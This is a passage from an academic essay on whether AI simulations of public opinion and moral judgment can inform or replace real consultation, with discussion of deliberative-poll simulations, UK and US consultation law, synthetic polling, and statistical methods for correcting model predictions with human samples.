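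Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that research has confirmed the hypothesis, citing the first test, Vidmar and Sarat (1976), *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. But Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, review that test and several later ones and find them inconclusive. In the 1976 study, 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, each read one of four essays. These covered the weakness of the case for deterrence, other problems such as discrimination and botched executions, both of these, or a topic unrelated to the death penalty. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most still did not oppose it. The session lasted only an hour and left no time for discussion.

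Later studies gave people more time, with mixed results. In a small Canadian study from 1981, 39 students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then met in discussion groups. About half supported the death penalty at the start, but 71% opposed it by the end. In a 1991 study from Alabama, 190 students took a 40-hour class on the death penalty over four weeks. Support fell modestly, and most students were still in favour afterwards. A model trained on the Canadian results would have greatly overestimated how much the class changed the Alabama students' views.

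The effect may not last either. Bohm and Vogel, in *More than ten years after*, followed students who had taken a class on the death penalty. On two general measures of opinion, support for the death penalty fell after the class but returned to its original level two to three years later. The students' judgment at the end of the class was the better informed one if they later forgot the facts, but the later judgment was more considered if they had thought it over and changed their minds again. Anyone building a model would have to choose which of these judgments it should predict.

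The results also depend on which facts people receive. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010) gave 187 undergraduates information that either supported or opposed the death penalty, but not both. Students who initially opposed it became less opposed, while those in favour did not change significantly, the reverse of what Marshall expected. Studies also differ on which facts matter most. In a small pilot study by Clarke and colleagues, support fell after people read about the execution of innocent people. But in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, which followed 122 people through death penalty classes, knowledge about cost, deterrence and the race of victims predicted changes in opinion, and knowledge about innocence did not.

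Marshall's exception for retributivists is doubtful too. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* (Watamura, Ioku and Mukai, 2023) reports four experiments in Japan and presents the results as a refutation of it. Clarke and colleagues explain that retributivists might respond to evidence because someone who thinks the guilty deserve to die has a reason to care whether courts convict the innocent.

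This evidence supports a weak form of the argument's second step, because information can change moral judgments and researchers can measure the change. But they have not found a stable effect that a model could learn once and apply elsewhere. According to Gallup figures quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, 56% of Americans considered the death penalty morally acceptable in May 2025. Researchers building a model of raw judgments can use that figure as a target. To model informed judgments, they would first have to decide whether "informed" means an hour with an essay, a month of classes or what people think three years later.

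### Who decides what counts as a distortion?

An experiment can show that something changes people's judgments, but not that it makes those judgments worse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on participants to decide that, which works well in clear cases. For example, most people in their surveys agreed that race, gender and religion should not affect who gets a kidney.

However, people can agree that bias is bad and still disagree about what is biased. A mother might think that parents of young children should have priority for a ventilator, while a neighbour without children calls this favouritism. Participants in the kidney surveys also disagreed about whether dependents should count. The builders take a side in this moral dispute whether or not they correct for the mother's preference.

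Emotion is even harder to classify. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg object only to excessive emotion, because intense anger, disgust or fear can make people fixate on a few facts or on irrelevant ones. But a strong feeling may also be how someone notices a moral reason. For example, a nurse who once had to switch off the ventilator of a patient who wanted to live may be horrified by a rule that lets doctors move ventilators between patients, while residents who have never seen this done accept the rule calmly. A model corrected for strong emotion would move her judgment towards theirs, even though she knows more about what the rule involves.

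### Corrections that overlap and can't be checked

The effects of separate corrections may not add up. Suppose 60% of residents support an age rule. Telling them the survival rates lowers support by 20 points, and showing them a simpler version of the case lowers it by 15. If the two corrections change different people's minds, using both lowers support to 25%. But if everyone who responds to the simpler version also responds to the survival rates, support only falls to 40%.

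Researchers could find out by testing the corrections together. Four levels of information, three levels of complexity, and traits either visible or hidden make 24 combinations. With 200 people per combination, a single question would require 4,800 people. The corrections can also conflict, because showing three features of a case instead of nine makes it simpler but gives people less information.

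With enough participants, builders could check the model's predictions for each combination against the judgments of new people. But nobody can observe the idealised judgment that the final prediction describes. If residents who had studied the matter for a month still disagreed with the model, its defenders could always reply that the residents were not yet informed or impartial enough.

This makes one objection in the paper, that people will find it hard to detect a moral AI's mistakes, more serious than Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allow. They reply that the danger is exaggerated, that developers can reduce it, and that the benefits outweigh it. They also compare the model to GPS, which drivers sensibly trust over their own sense of direction. But a driver whose GPS is wrong notices on reaching the wrong street, while a hospital that followed a wrong prediction of idealised judgment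 might never find out.

Often it is also simpler to inform people and ask what they think than to predict what they would say if informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest applying their method to cancer patients who join early trials of new drugs, to find out whether they would still take part if they knew the odds. Many of these patients greatly overestimate their chance of benefiting. A doctor could tell them the odds, check that they have understood, and ask them again. A prediction is more useful when there is no time for this, as for the surgeon at 3 a.m.

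### Simulating South Korea's nuclear debate

The closest observable standard is considered judgment, such as the views of the Londoners who changed their minds about triage during their workshops. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Such polls survey a panel of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. This was more a policy question than a purely moral one, but it involved trade-offs between present costs and risks to other people, including future generations.

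In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used records from the first survey to simulate the poll with six language models. They chose 498 records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They made an agent from each record by prompting a language model with that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The prompt normally left out the person's opinion about the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of the arguments on both sides and answered again. They then held three rounds of discussion in 83 groups of six.

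In a comparison condition, each agent produced the same number of turns but saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, excluding the undecided.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After talking to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
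| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Five of the six models differed significantly from the panel at the start. After discussion, all six had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The closest model was 10 points off, whereas assuming that the panel's first answers would not change would have given an error of only 2.2 points.

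Many members of the real panel made up their minds during the discussion, but the balance between the two sides hardly changed. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could also choose "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model. Two of the models had no undecided agents left after the discussion.

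The simulated discussion also seems to have worked differently from a human one. Agents that talked to themselves ended within 9 points of those that had a discussion, so much of the change did not depend on hearing anyone else. Jang and colleagues also gave each agent an argument against its own position and varied only who had supposedly made it. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 75% switched sides when no source was given, 34% when the argument was attributed to an expert, 18% when it was attributed to another participant, and 93% when it was attributed to the agent itself. In all six models, an argument was less persuasive when attributed to another participant than when no source was given. A simulation like this is therefore a poor way to find out what residents would learn from one another.

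Memorization of the poll doesn't explain the errors. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume construction. Replacing the plant's name with an invented one brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel, and it moved three further away.

The real panel met for three days, with expert presentations, question sessions and moderators, while each agent only read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. A richer simulation might do better. Telling agents their real counterparts' initial answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents kept the side they were given.

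The simulated discussions were better at producing arguments. In separate debates on environmental and family policy, GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues think producing arguments may be a more promising use of the simulations, though they had no human arguments for comparison.

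### Civil discussions without much disagreement

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares simulated discussions with human ones on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The analysis covers 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, using models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the runs, the agents answered a survey twice with no discussion in between, to show how much their answers changed without it.

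The agents' manners were nearly as good as people's. On a scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, they scored 2.94 on average, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. To see whether the groups also reasoned better after discussion, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Members rate a list of statements about the topic and rank several policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate, then take the gap between the two:

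DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap)

Suppose two members of a hospital panel have very similar views on fairness and survival (correlation 0.8) but rank the triage policies quite differently (correlation 0.3). Their gap is 0.5, which suggests that they connect principles to policies in different ways. If the average gap in the group were also 0.5, the group would score 0. If discussion reduced the average gap to 0.4, the score would rise to 0.2. A group whose members disagree strongly can still score well, as long as they disagree about policies about as much as they disagree about principles.

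In the human assemblies, the DRI rose by 0.099 on average. When given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the models' groups gained about 0.029 compared with groups that had no discussion. The largest gain was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative on more ethically contested topics, including Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala. With only 12 topics, these differences are suggestive at best, but a triage rule is more like the contested topics.

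The agents were also too similar before discussion. The average distance between members' survey answers was 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for people. Discussion brought people slightly closer together (−1.2) but moved the agents slightly further apart (+0.3 to +0.4). The agents' similarity matters when interpreting the DRI, because a group whose members all gave the same answers would score a perfect 1, even if they shared a prejudice.

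Flechtner tried to fix the lack of variety by giving the agents personas based on real participants' answers. In 60 discussions on three topics, this raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the statements but not about the policies, whereas people's agreement had grown more on policies. Flechtner concludes that current models can support human deliberation, for example by summarising information or suggesting considerations people missed, but should not count as participants whose reasoning has independent weight.

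A model might still be able to predict considered judgments without simulating a discussion. Neither study tested this. This approach would be closer to the proposal by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who want to learn the effects of information from data about people. Builders could train a model on surveys taken before and after many real deliberations, then test it on a later one. But the 12 assemblies in Flechtner's comparison had only 407 participants in total, and a model would need to learn from their data how opinions might change on a subject that none of them had discussed.

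## Can a simulation satisfy a duty to consult?

Suppose a model could accurately predict how each resident would answer any question the hospital asked about a triage rule, both before and after discussion. The model could then replace consultation as a source of information. But consultation also lets people do other things, and the table compares these with what the model could offer.

| What people can do in a consultation | What an accurate model could do | What would be missing |
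|---|---|---|
| Give their opinion | Predict it | Very little, as far as information goes |
| Raise points that nobody asked about | Suggest points that people have raised elsewhere | Local facts that nobody has written down |
| Change their minds | Predict what they would think after discussion | The discussion itself |
| Bargain | Estimate which compromises they would accept | An agreement that binds anyone |
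| Refuse | Predict a refusal | Anyone who has refused |
| Hold the hospital to account | Draft the questions they would ask | Someone who can demand an answer, complain or sue |

A model might correctly predict that residents would accept a hospital's rule after a day's discussion. But if the hospital skipped the discussion, they would still oppose the rule when it took effect. Bargaining has a similar problem. A model might correctly predict that a disability charity would drop its opposition if patients could appeal, but the charity would have agreed to nothing and could still go to court.

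Neither a simulation nor an ordinary survey lets people bargain, so a hospital loses less by simulating a survey than by simulating a consultation. But Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew Research Center, argues in the center's *Q&A* that polls give the public a voice. For her, the point of polling is to ask real people, even if AI gets better at imitating their answers.

### Opinions and political standing

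In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) raises an objection to simulated consultation but is otherwise fairly hopeful about AI and justice. Neuman starts from Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the principles of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Real people can't forget who they are. A language model has no class, race or family of its own, but it has learned from text about many kinds of people, so Neuman thinks its judgments might approximate a "view from everywhere".

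Neuman is more sceptical about persona prompting. A model prompted to answer as a poor woman doesn't become vulnerable to eviction. A serious simulation of a group would have to reproduce how its members make trade-offs and disagree, but a model may only copy the group's vocabulary or match its average survey answers. Neuman argues that even a validated simulation could not replace participation, because people have political standing as well as opinions. Neuman calls simulated representation, without voice or accountability, "technocratic ventriloquism". A government that asks a model what a community would say has not met its obligation to consult that community.

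Neuman says little about what standing consists of, but voting is a useful comparison. If an official cast everyone's ballot according to a perfect prediction, the result would be the same, but voters would have lost the power to choose otherwise. Consultation gives people less power than a vote, since the hospital can consider their answers and still reject them. But residents still decide what to say, whether to say it, and whom else to tell. In a simulation, the hospital and the developer make those choices.

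*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) also centers on this loss of control. It reviews 16 proposals for replacing human participants in research and AI development, including the papers by Argyle and colleagues and by Dillion and colleagues. Fourteen proposals mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome some obstacles, such as invented facts, outdated attitudes and poor coverage of minority opinion, but argue that conflicts with three values would remain.

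Representation requires a process to reflect people's interests and respond when these change, and inclusion requires sharing power. Real participants can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent or resist, and replacing them with a model removes these options. They can also report unethical conduct to a regulator or a journalist, which Agnew and colleagues did not expect a model to do.

The third value is understanding. Researchers interpret a participant's answer partly by imagining themselves in that person's place. If an alien pressed "2" on a seven-point scale, researchers would have no good reason to call this a preference. Language models are less foreign because they learned from human text, but Agnew and colleagues still doubt that a researcher can imagine being in a model's place.

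The objection about understanding is weaker if the model has a long record of correct predictions. A hospital could rely on its forecasts without knowing what it is like to be the model, much as people rely on weather forecasts. The objection about inclusion doesn't depend on accuracy, so a more accurate model would not resolve it.

Agnew and colleagues allow that participants may want to give up their role, but someone would have to ask them. Participants could help set the agenda, check whether the simulation presents their concerns, and seek redress if it doesn't. For example, a disability group might let the hospital test early drafts on a model its members had checked, saving their own time for later drafts. The model would then have some authority, but only because the group had agreed to its use and could change its mind.

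### Two legal tests

A patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious, and doctors may have only minutes to try a new drug. The US rule *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24, current text in eCFR) lets an ethics committee approve such a trial without every patient's consent. Among other conditions, the patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer patients the prospect of direct benefit. The rule also requires consultation with representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come.

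The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this as two-way discussion before the committee decides. Its nonbinding guidance recommends that researchers tell people about the trial, explain why they can't obtain consent, and listen and respond to people's views. Researchers should also explain any way to opt out, such as wearing a medical bracelet. Informing elected officials is not enough on its own.

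A simulation could predict people's views, but it would not tell anyone about the trial, and one of the FDA's stated goals is to show respect by informing the community in advance. The best argument for using a simulation is that the FDA lists surveys among the acceptable methods, and a simulation might predict a survey's results perfectly. Even then, it would not inform people as a real survey informs those who answer it.

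Under the guidance, the committee also should not assume that nobody objects just because few people attend a meeting, and it may ask for more effort to reach those who did not attend. A model would make it tempting to predict their views instead.

Consultation under this rule is not consent, and communities have no formal veto, but the committee can act on their objections. If a religious group opposes a trial, the committee could exclude its members. If a community objects strongly enough, the committee may decide against holding the trial there. A committee that approves a trial despite objections should record its reasons.

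In the UK, courts assess consultations by the Gunning principles. They come from a 1985 case in which a judge quashed a London borough's decision to close two schools. The Supreme Court endorsed them in the Haringey case about council tax support, in a passage that Legal Action Group reproduces:

1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal and respond intelligently.
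3. It must give them adequate time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the results into account.

A hospital could give a model its reasons and six weeks to respond, but residents would have received neither. It could also study the model's output conscientiously without considering anything a resident had said. In the Haringey case, the statute required the council to consult "persons" likely to have an interest in the scheme, and a synthetic respondent is not a person and has no interest in it. Lord Reed, one of the judges, said the purpose of this duty must be to ensure public participation in the decision. The judges were not considering AI, but it is hard to see how a simulation that involves no members of the public could serve that purpose.

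The hospital could still use a model to prepare a real consultation. But if staff settle on a rule because the model predicts broad support, and only then ask residents, the proposal is no longer at a formative stage, which creates a legal risk.

However, Lord Reed also said that there is no general common-law duty to consult the people a measure may affect. The duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice. Without any of these, relying on a simulation would not breach a duty to consult, even if it was a poor substitute. Even when a consultation was unlawful, courts don't always order a new one. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but thought that ordering another would be disproportionate.

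### Simulated opinion in public debate

A simulation can influence policy even if no official treats it as a consultation. In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a non-profit in Arkansas, launched a plan to halve US maternal mortality within five years. It had commissioned research from Aaru, a company that simulates populations with AI.

Heartland Forward (2026) announced "A Clear National Mandate" in a press release headed "Heartland Forward Calls It a National Priority". The release said that more than two-thirds of Americans in every region tested supported more federal funding, longer Medicaid coverage after birth and paid maternity leave. A note near the end mentioned "simulation-based polling" but described it as surveying adults across the country. The results summary, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), also presented its figures as the views of "Americans" and explained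 only at the end that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals.

On the same day, the news site Axios reported Aaru's finding that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. According to an editor's note, Axios updated the story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), to state that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) gave the organisation's figure that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, without mentioning the simulation. That story also covered a live policy dispute. Arkansas is the only state that has not extended Medicaid coverage after birth from 60 days to a year, and a state legislator hopes to reintroduce a bill in 2027 that would do so.

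The figures on policy may be close to what a real poll would find. But according to the summary, nearly 60% of respondents also said that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have had no such experiences, so this figure is at best an estimate of real people's experiences. The word "mandate" is misleading too, because the public had not expressed the views in question. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* quotes a similar objection from Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, who argue that polling data has value only if it summarises the beliefs of actual humans.

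Political campaigns are also interested in simulation. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher who has studied when parties can use simulated focus groups.

Evidence that governments simulate the public is much thinner. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to policy, but names no agency. The PSC, a consultancy, promotes "synthetic representatives" to policymakers as a way to bring back voices from a consultation as a policy develops, though it says they don't replace human judgment. According to a summary of The Spectator Australia's *Civil Servants Turn to AI Ministers to Test Policy Plans* (2025), UK departments have tested proposals on AI "clones" of ministers. The clones would help officials predict what ministers will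 accept rather than what the public thinks.

The better-documented government tools process what real people wrote. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has built one called Consult, which sorts consultation responses into themes. According to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, officials will soon stop reading every response to some major consultations, though they will still review the themes and the sorting. As of September 2026, DSIT was testing Consult on a small number of consultations and planned a wider release in 2027.

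An authority that uses Consult may struggle to show that it conscientiously considered a response no official read, as the fourth Gunning principle requires. But the people who responded can at least complain if the tool distorts their views. In one pilot, planners let people amend the AI's summary of their comment before submitting it, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a post from the UK housing ministry's digital team. About 5% of respondents to the planners' most recent consultation opted out of AI summaries, and staff analysed their comments by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

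### Real consultations have faults too

Defenders of simulation can object that real consultations often fall far short of the ideal. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" create policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. A model that listed likely objections would have been an improvement, because the group would otherwise have consulted nobody.

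Consultations that do take place can be small, late or dominated by organised interests. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and vaping and received almost 120,000 responses. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that more than three-quarters came from bots, and that almost all of these opposed restrictions on vapes. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans on disposable vapes.

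The health department detected the bots and excluded them from its analysis. An accurate model would have been a much better guide to public opinion than the raw count. Even the genuine responses came only from people who chose to reply, so a government that wants to measure public opinion would do better with a random-sample poll. The bots were also a kind of simulated public, dangerous because officials might have mistaken them for people. Aaru's figures carried a similar risk when readers took them for an ordinary poll.

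Some failures have little to do with missing information. One of Gilbert's own examples is a 2014 reform that split the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. The Ministry of Justice went ahead without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. It paid private companies partly by results, although data on reoffending took two years to arrive. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers £467 million. A simulation of the staff would have added little, since the real staff had already objected. Ministers could ignore simulated objections even more easily than real ones, because simulated staff can't take their complaints to the press.

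Defenders can also point out that some people, such as unconscious patients in emergency trials, cannot be asked in time. But under the US rule for these trials, researchers involve other people rather than simulate the patient's answer. They consult people at risk of the same condition beforehand, and later try to reach the patient's representative or family before treatment. The FDA suggests using records of the last 50 to 100 patients to find out who is at risk. For a trial on children's seizures, it suggests consulting parents and advocacy groups, and perhaps the children themselves.

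A hospital can similarly consult people about triage before the next pandemic. But an unforeseen emergency, such as a new disease, could still force a decision within a day. A simulation might then be the only quick source of evidence about residents' views. The hospital can reasonably use one as a stopgap if it discloses that it did so and sets a date to consult residents directly.

The strongest reply is that a simulation may reveal arguments that a real consultation would miss. Neuman thinks validated simulations could help officials anticipate objections, identify groups that would experience a policy differently, and notice wording that hides unequal burdens. For this purpose, the model doesn't need to estimate how many people hold a view, because staff can check its points directly and include them in the consultation document.

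These replies make a good case for adding simulation to consultation, and for using it when nobody would otherwise be asked, but they don't justify replacing a consultation that the hospital could hold. If a consultation reaches too few people, the hospital can invite more. Replacing it with a simulation would leave even those few without a say.

### Would cheap simulation crowd out consultation?

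A simulation introduced to supplement consultation could gradually replace it. eWEEK warns that synthetic consultation may crowd out slower and messier forms of engagement, especially when budgets are tight. Analysing the responses to one consultation can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to DSIT's page on Consult, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. A simulated panel could answer the same day at a much lower cost. Accuracy scores don't measure whether people have the chance to refuse or bargain, so a more accurate model would increase the pressure to stop asking them.

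AI could also lead authorities to consult more often, if tools like Consult make responses much cheaper to analyse. Other tools could improve consultation meetings. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which transcribes small-group discussions and identifies themes while participants are still in the room, so that they can challenge its interpretation.

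eWEEK gives no figures, so crowding out is a plausible worry rather than an established effect. Researchers could test it by counting how many consultations authorities hold, and how many people take part, before and after they start using simulations. A statutory duty should limit the effect, because an authority that skips a required consultation risks losing in court. Voluntary consultations, such as a workshop on triage that no law requires, are more vulnerable. A hospital that wants to protect its workshop could set the date and the budget before anyone runs the model.

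## How can human judgment keep correcting the predictions?

If a hospital doubts a model's predictions about a draft triage rule, it can ask a few hundred residents the same question, measure how far the predictions are from their answers, and correct all the predictions by that amount. This works only if the model hasn't already influenced the residents' answers.

### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

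Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. For an average, the formula is:

corrected estimate = average prediction for the large group + average of (human answer − prediction) in the human sample

In an invented example, the hospital has basic details about 10,400 residents. It picks 400 at random and asks whether they approve of the rule, while a model predicts a yes or no for everyone. The model predicts 62% approval among the 10,000 residents whom nobody asked. Among the other 400 it predicts 60%, but only 48% actually approve. The model is therefore 12 points too optimistic, and the corrected estimate is:

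62 + (48 − 60) = 50%

If the hospital had relied on the 10,000 predictions alone, it would have reported 62%, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin reflects only sampling error, not the model's mistakes. The corrected figure is 50%, plus or minus four points.

Starting with the residents' answers gives the same result: 48 + (62 − 60) = 50. The model's general overestimate cancels out, so predictions of 72% and 70% would also give an estimate of 50%. The model contributes only the difference between its two predictions, which suggests that the 400 residents happen to be slightly less favourable than everyone else.

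How much that hint is worth depends on how closely the predictions follow individual answers. The standard error, which measures the typical chance error in an estimate, is:

√(d² / n + p² / N)

Here n is the number of people asked, N is the number of extra predictions, d is the standard deviation of the differences between answers and predictions, and p is the standard deviation of the predictions. If, for example, the model wrongly counted 59 of the 400 residents as supporters and 11 as opponents, d would be about 0.4. The standard error would then be about 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 answers alone. A survey without a model would need about 590 people to be as precise, a number called the effective sample size.

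### When predictions add nothing

A model that predicts the same answer for everyone adds nothing to the survey. If it predicts that all 10,400 residents approve, the corrected estimate is 100 + (48 − 100) = 48%, which is what the survey found. This could easily happen, since simulated respondents often vary much less than people do.

Random guesses are worse than useless in the original formula, because they add noise. If the model in the example had guessed at random while predicting the same overall percentages, the 400 answers would have done the work of only about 200. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model's contribution a weight:

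corrected estimate = 48 + weight × (62 − 60)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. A computer chooses the weight that should make the estimate most precise, so the weight falls towards zero if the predictions turn out to be useless. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66. The estimate becomes 49.3%, and the effective sample size rises from 590 to about 710. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased. A poor choice of weight therefore only reduces precision.

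### How many respondents is a model worth?

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply this method to language models. In their design, human answers are the standard, and predictions count only as possibly informative extra observations. They derive the effective sample size and a way to decide how many people and how many predictions to pay for. For an average with the best weight, the effective sample size is:

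n / (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

Here r is the correlation between predictions and answers. The table applies this to 400 residents and 10,000 predictions.

| Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 416 |
| 0.35 | 453 |
| 0.5 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,809 |

For a question about one rule, the relevant correlation is the one across people, which averaged only about 0.20 for Peng and colleagues' digital twins. At that level, 10,000 predictions would add as much precision as surveying 16 more residents.

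Results for moral judgments are only a little better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35, and even unlimited predictions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400. The paper also cites a study in which adding predictions to 100 human answers from two large social surveys increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.

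Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, give a more optimistic example. For a budget of $5,000, with each person costing $5 and each prediction one cent, their software recommends asking 970 people and buying predictions for another 7,500 cases. The expected precision is about the same as from asking 1,900 people, although the budget would pay for only 1,000 without predictions. But they invented the data, in which the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. A language model would need to be tested before anyone could expect correlations that high from it.

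Better models would help only up to a point. Hullman and colleagues point out that people's inconsistency limits how well anything can predict their answers, and the kidney studies also found such inconsistency.

A hospital may therefore find it easier to ask more people. At a correlation of 0.35, the predictions reduce the number of residents it needs to ask by about 53. Asking them would cost about £116 at £2.18 each, the highest rate paid in the first UK ventilator survey. The saving would be larger if the human answers came from day-long forums, but models have so far been poor at predicting how discussion changes people's views.

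### Who has to be in the human sample

The correction assumes that the people who answer resemble those whose answers the model predicts. In the example, the model might overestimate approval by 2 points among younger residents and 22 points among older ones. If each group makes up half the town, the average error is 12 points. But if 90% of the people who answer are young, the measured error is only 4 points, so the hospital reports 58% instead of 50%, and more predictions would not reveal the mistake.

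The hospital can survey older people at a higher rate, as long as it knows each resident's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. Correcting for people who don't reply is much harder, because residents who distrust the hospital may both refuse the survey and dislike the rule.

The people sampled also have to answer the same question that the predictions are about. If they judged familiar ventilator cases, their answers can't correct predictions about a new rule for moving ventilators between patients. Answers to a quick survey also can't correct predictions of considered judgments.

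Staff also shouldn't use the same answers both to improve the model and to measure its errors. If they try 50 prompts and keep the one whose predictions best match the 400 residents' answers, the match will partly be luck. They could use 100 of the answers to choose a prompt and keep the other 300 for the correction.

The prediction for a minority can be far off even when the total is accurate. Suppose that 10% of the residents are disabled, and the model overestimates approval by 39 points among them and by 9 points among everyone else. The average error is again 12 points. If staff subtract 12 points from the prediction for disabled residents, it will still be 27 points too high. The Pew study found that such errors can be especially large for some groups, so each group that the hospital reports on needs its own check. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 disabled residents,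 too few for a precise correction. If the differences vary as much as in the first example, reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 180 disabled residents.

Predictions need human correction even when their average accuracy is high. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate but badly distorted an estimated relationship between variables. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 40% of the time. This happens because the model's errors can be related to the trait under study. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) therefore recommends calibrating models for each subgroup and registering plans for a human comparison in advance.

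After measuring a model's errors once, staff may want to reuse the correction for the next rule without collecting new human judgments. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a way to check such corrections in product experiments by comparing them with a known human result. A simple linear correction missed that result by 3.8 standard errors, while two more flexible methods came within sampling error. The check can reject bad corrections, but one that passes on past data may still fail on a new moral question. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) likewise argues that matching people on some tasks isn't enough evidence that a model will match them on related ones. A new triage rule therefore needs a new human sample.

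### People who see the prediction first

Human answers can't correct a model properly if the model has already changed them. In a Duke University experiment reported in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues had participants answer 14 questions, then gave them a random assessment of their morality that supposedly came from an AI. Participants then chose which patient in each of 20 pairs should get a kidney. Those told they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with more years to live.

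The experiment appears on a research poster, which is weak evidence by itself, but its setup closely resembles the adviser that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose for the surgeon at 3 a.m. That adviser would also tell her what she values. If it wrongly predicts that she would favour the patient with more years to live, the prediction may lead her to favour that patient. Her choice would then seem to confirm the prediction, and if the adviser kept learning from her decisions, it would reinforce its own error.

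The effect was stronger when the assessment supposedly came from expert psychologists. Committees therefore have the same problem with respected colleagues, and removing the AI wouldn't make their members independent of one another.

Longer conversations can have lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as not harming people, and the other from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

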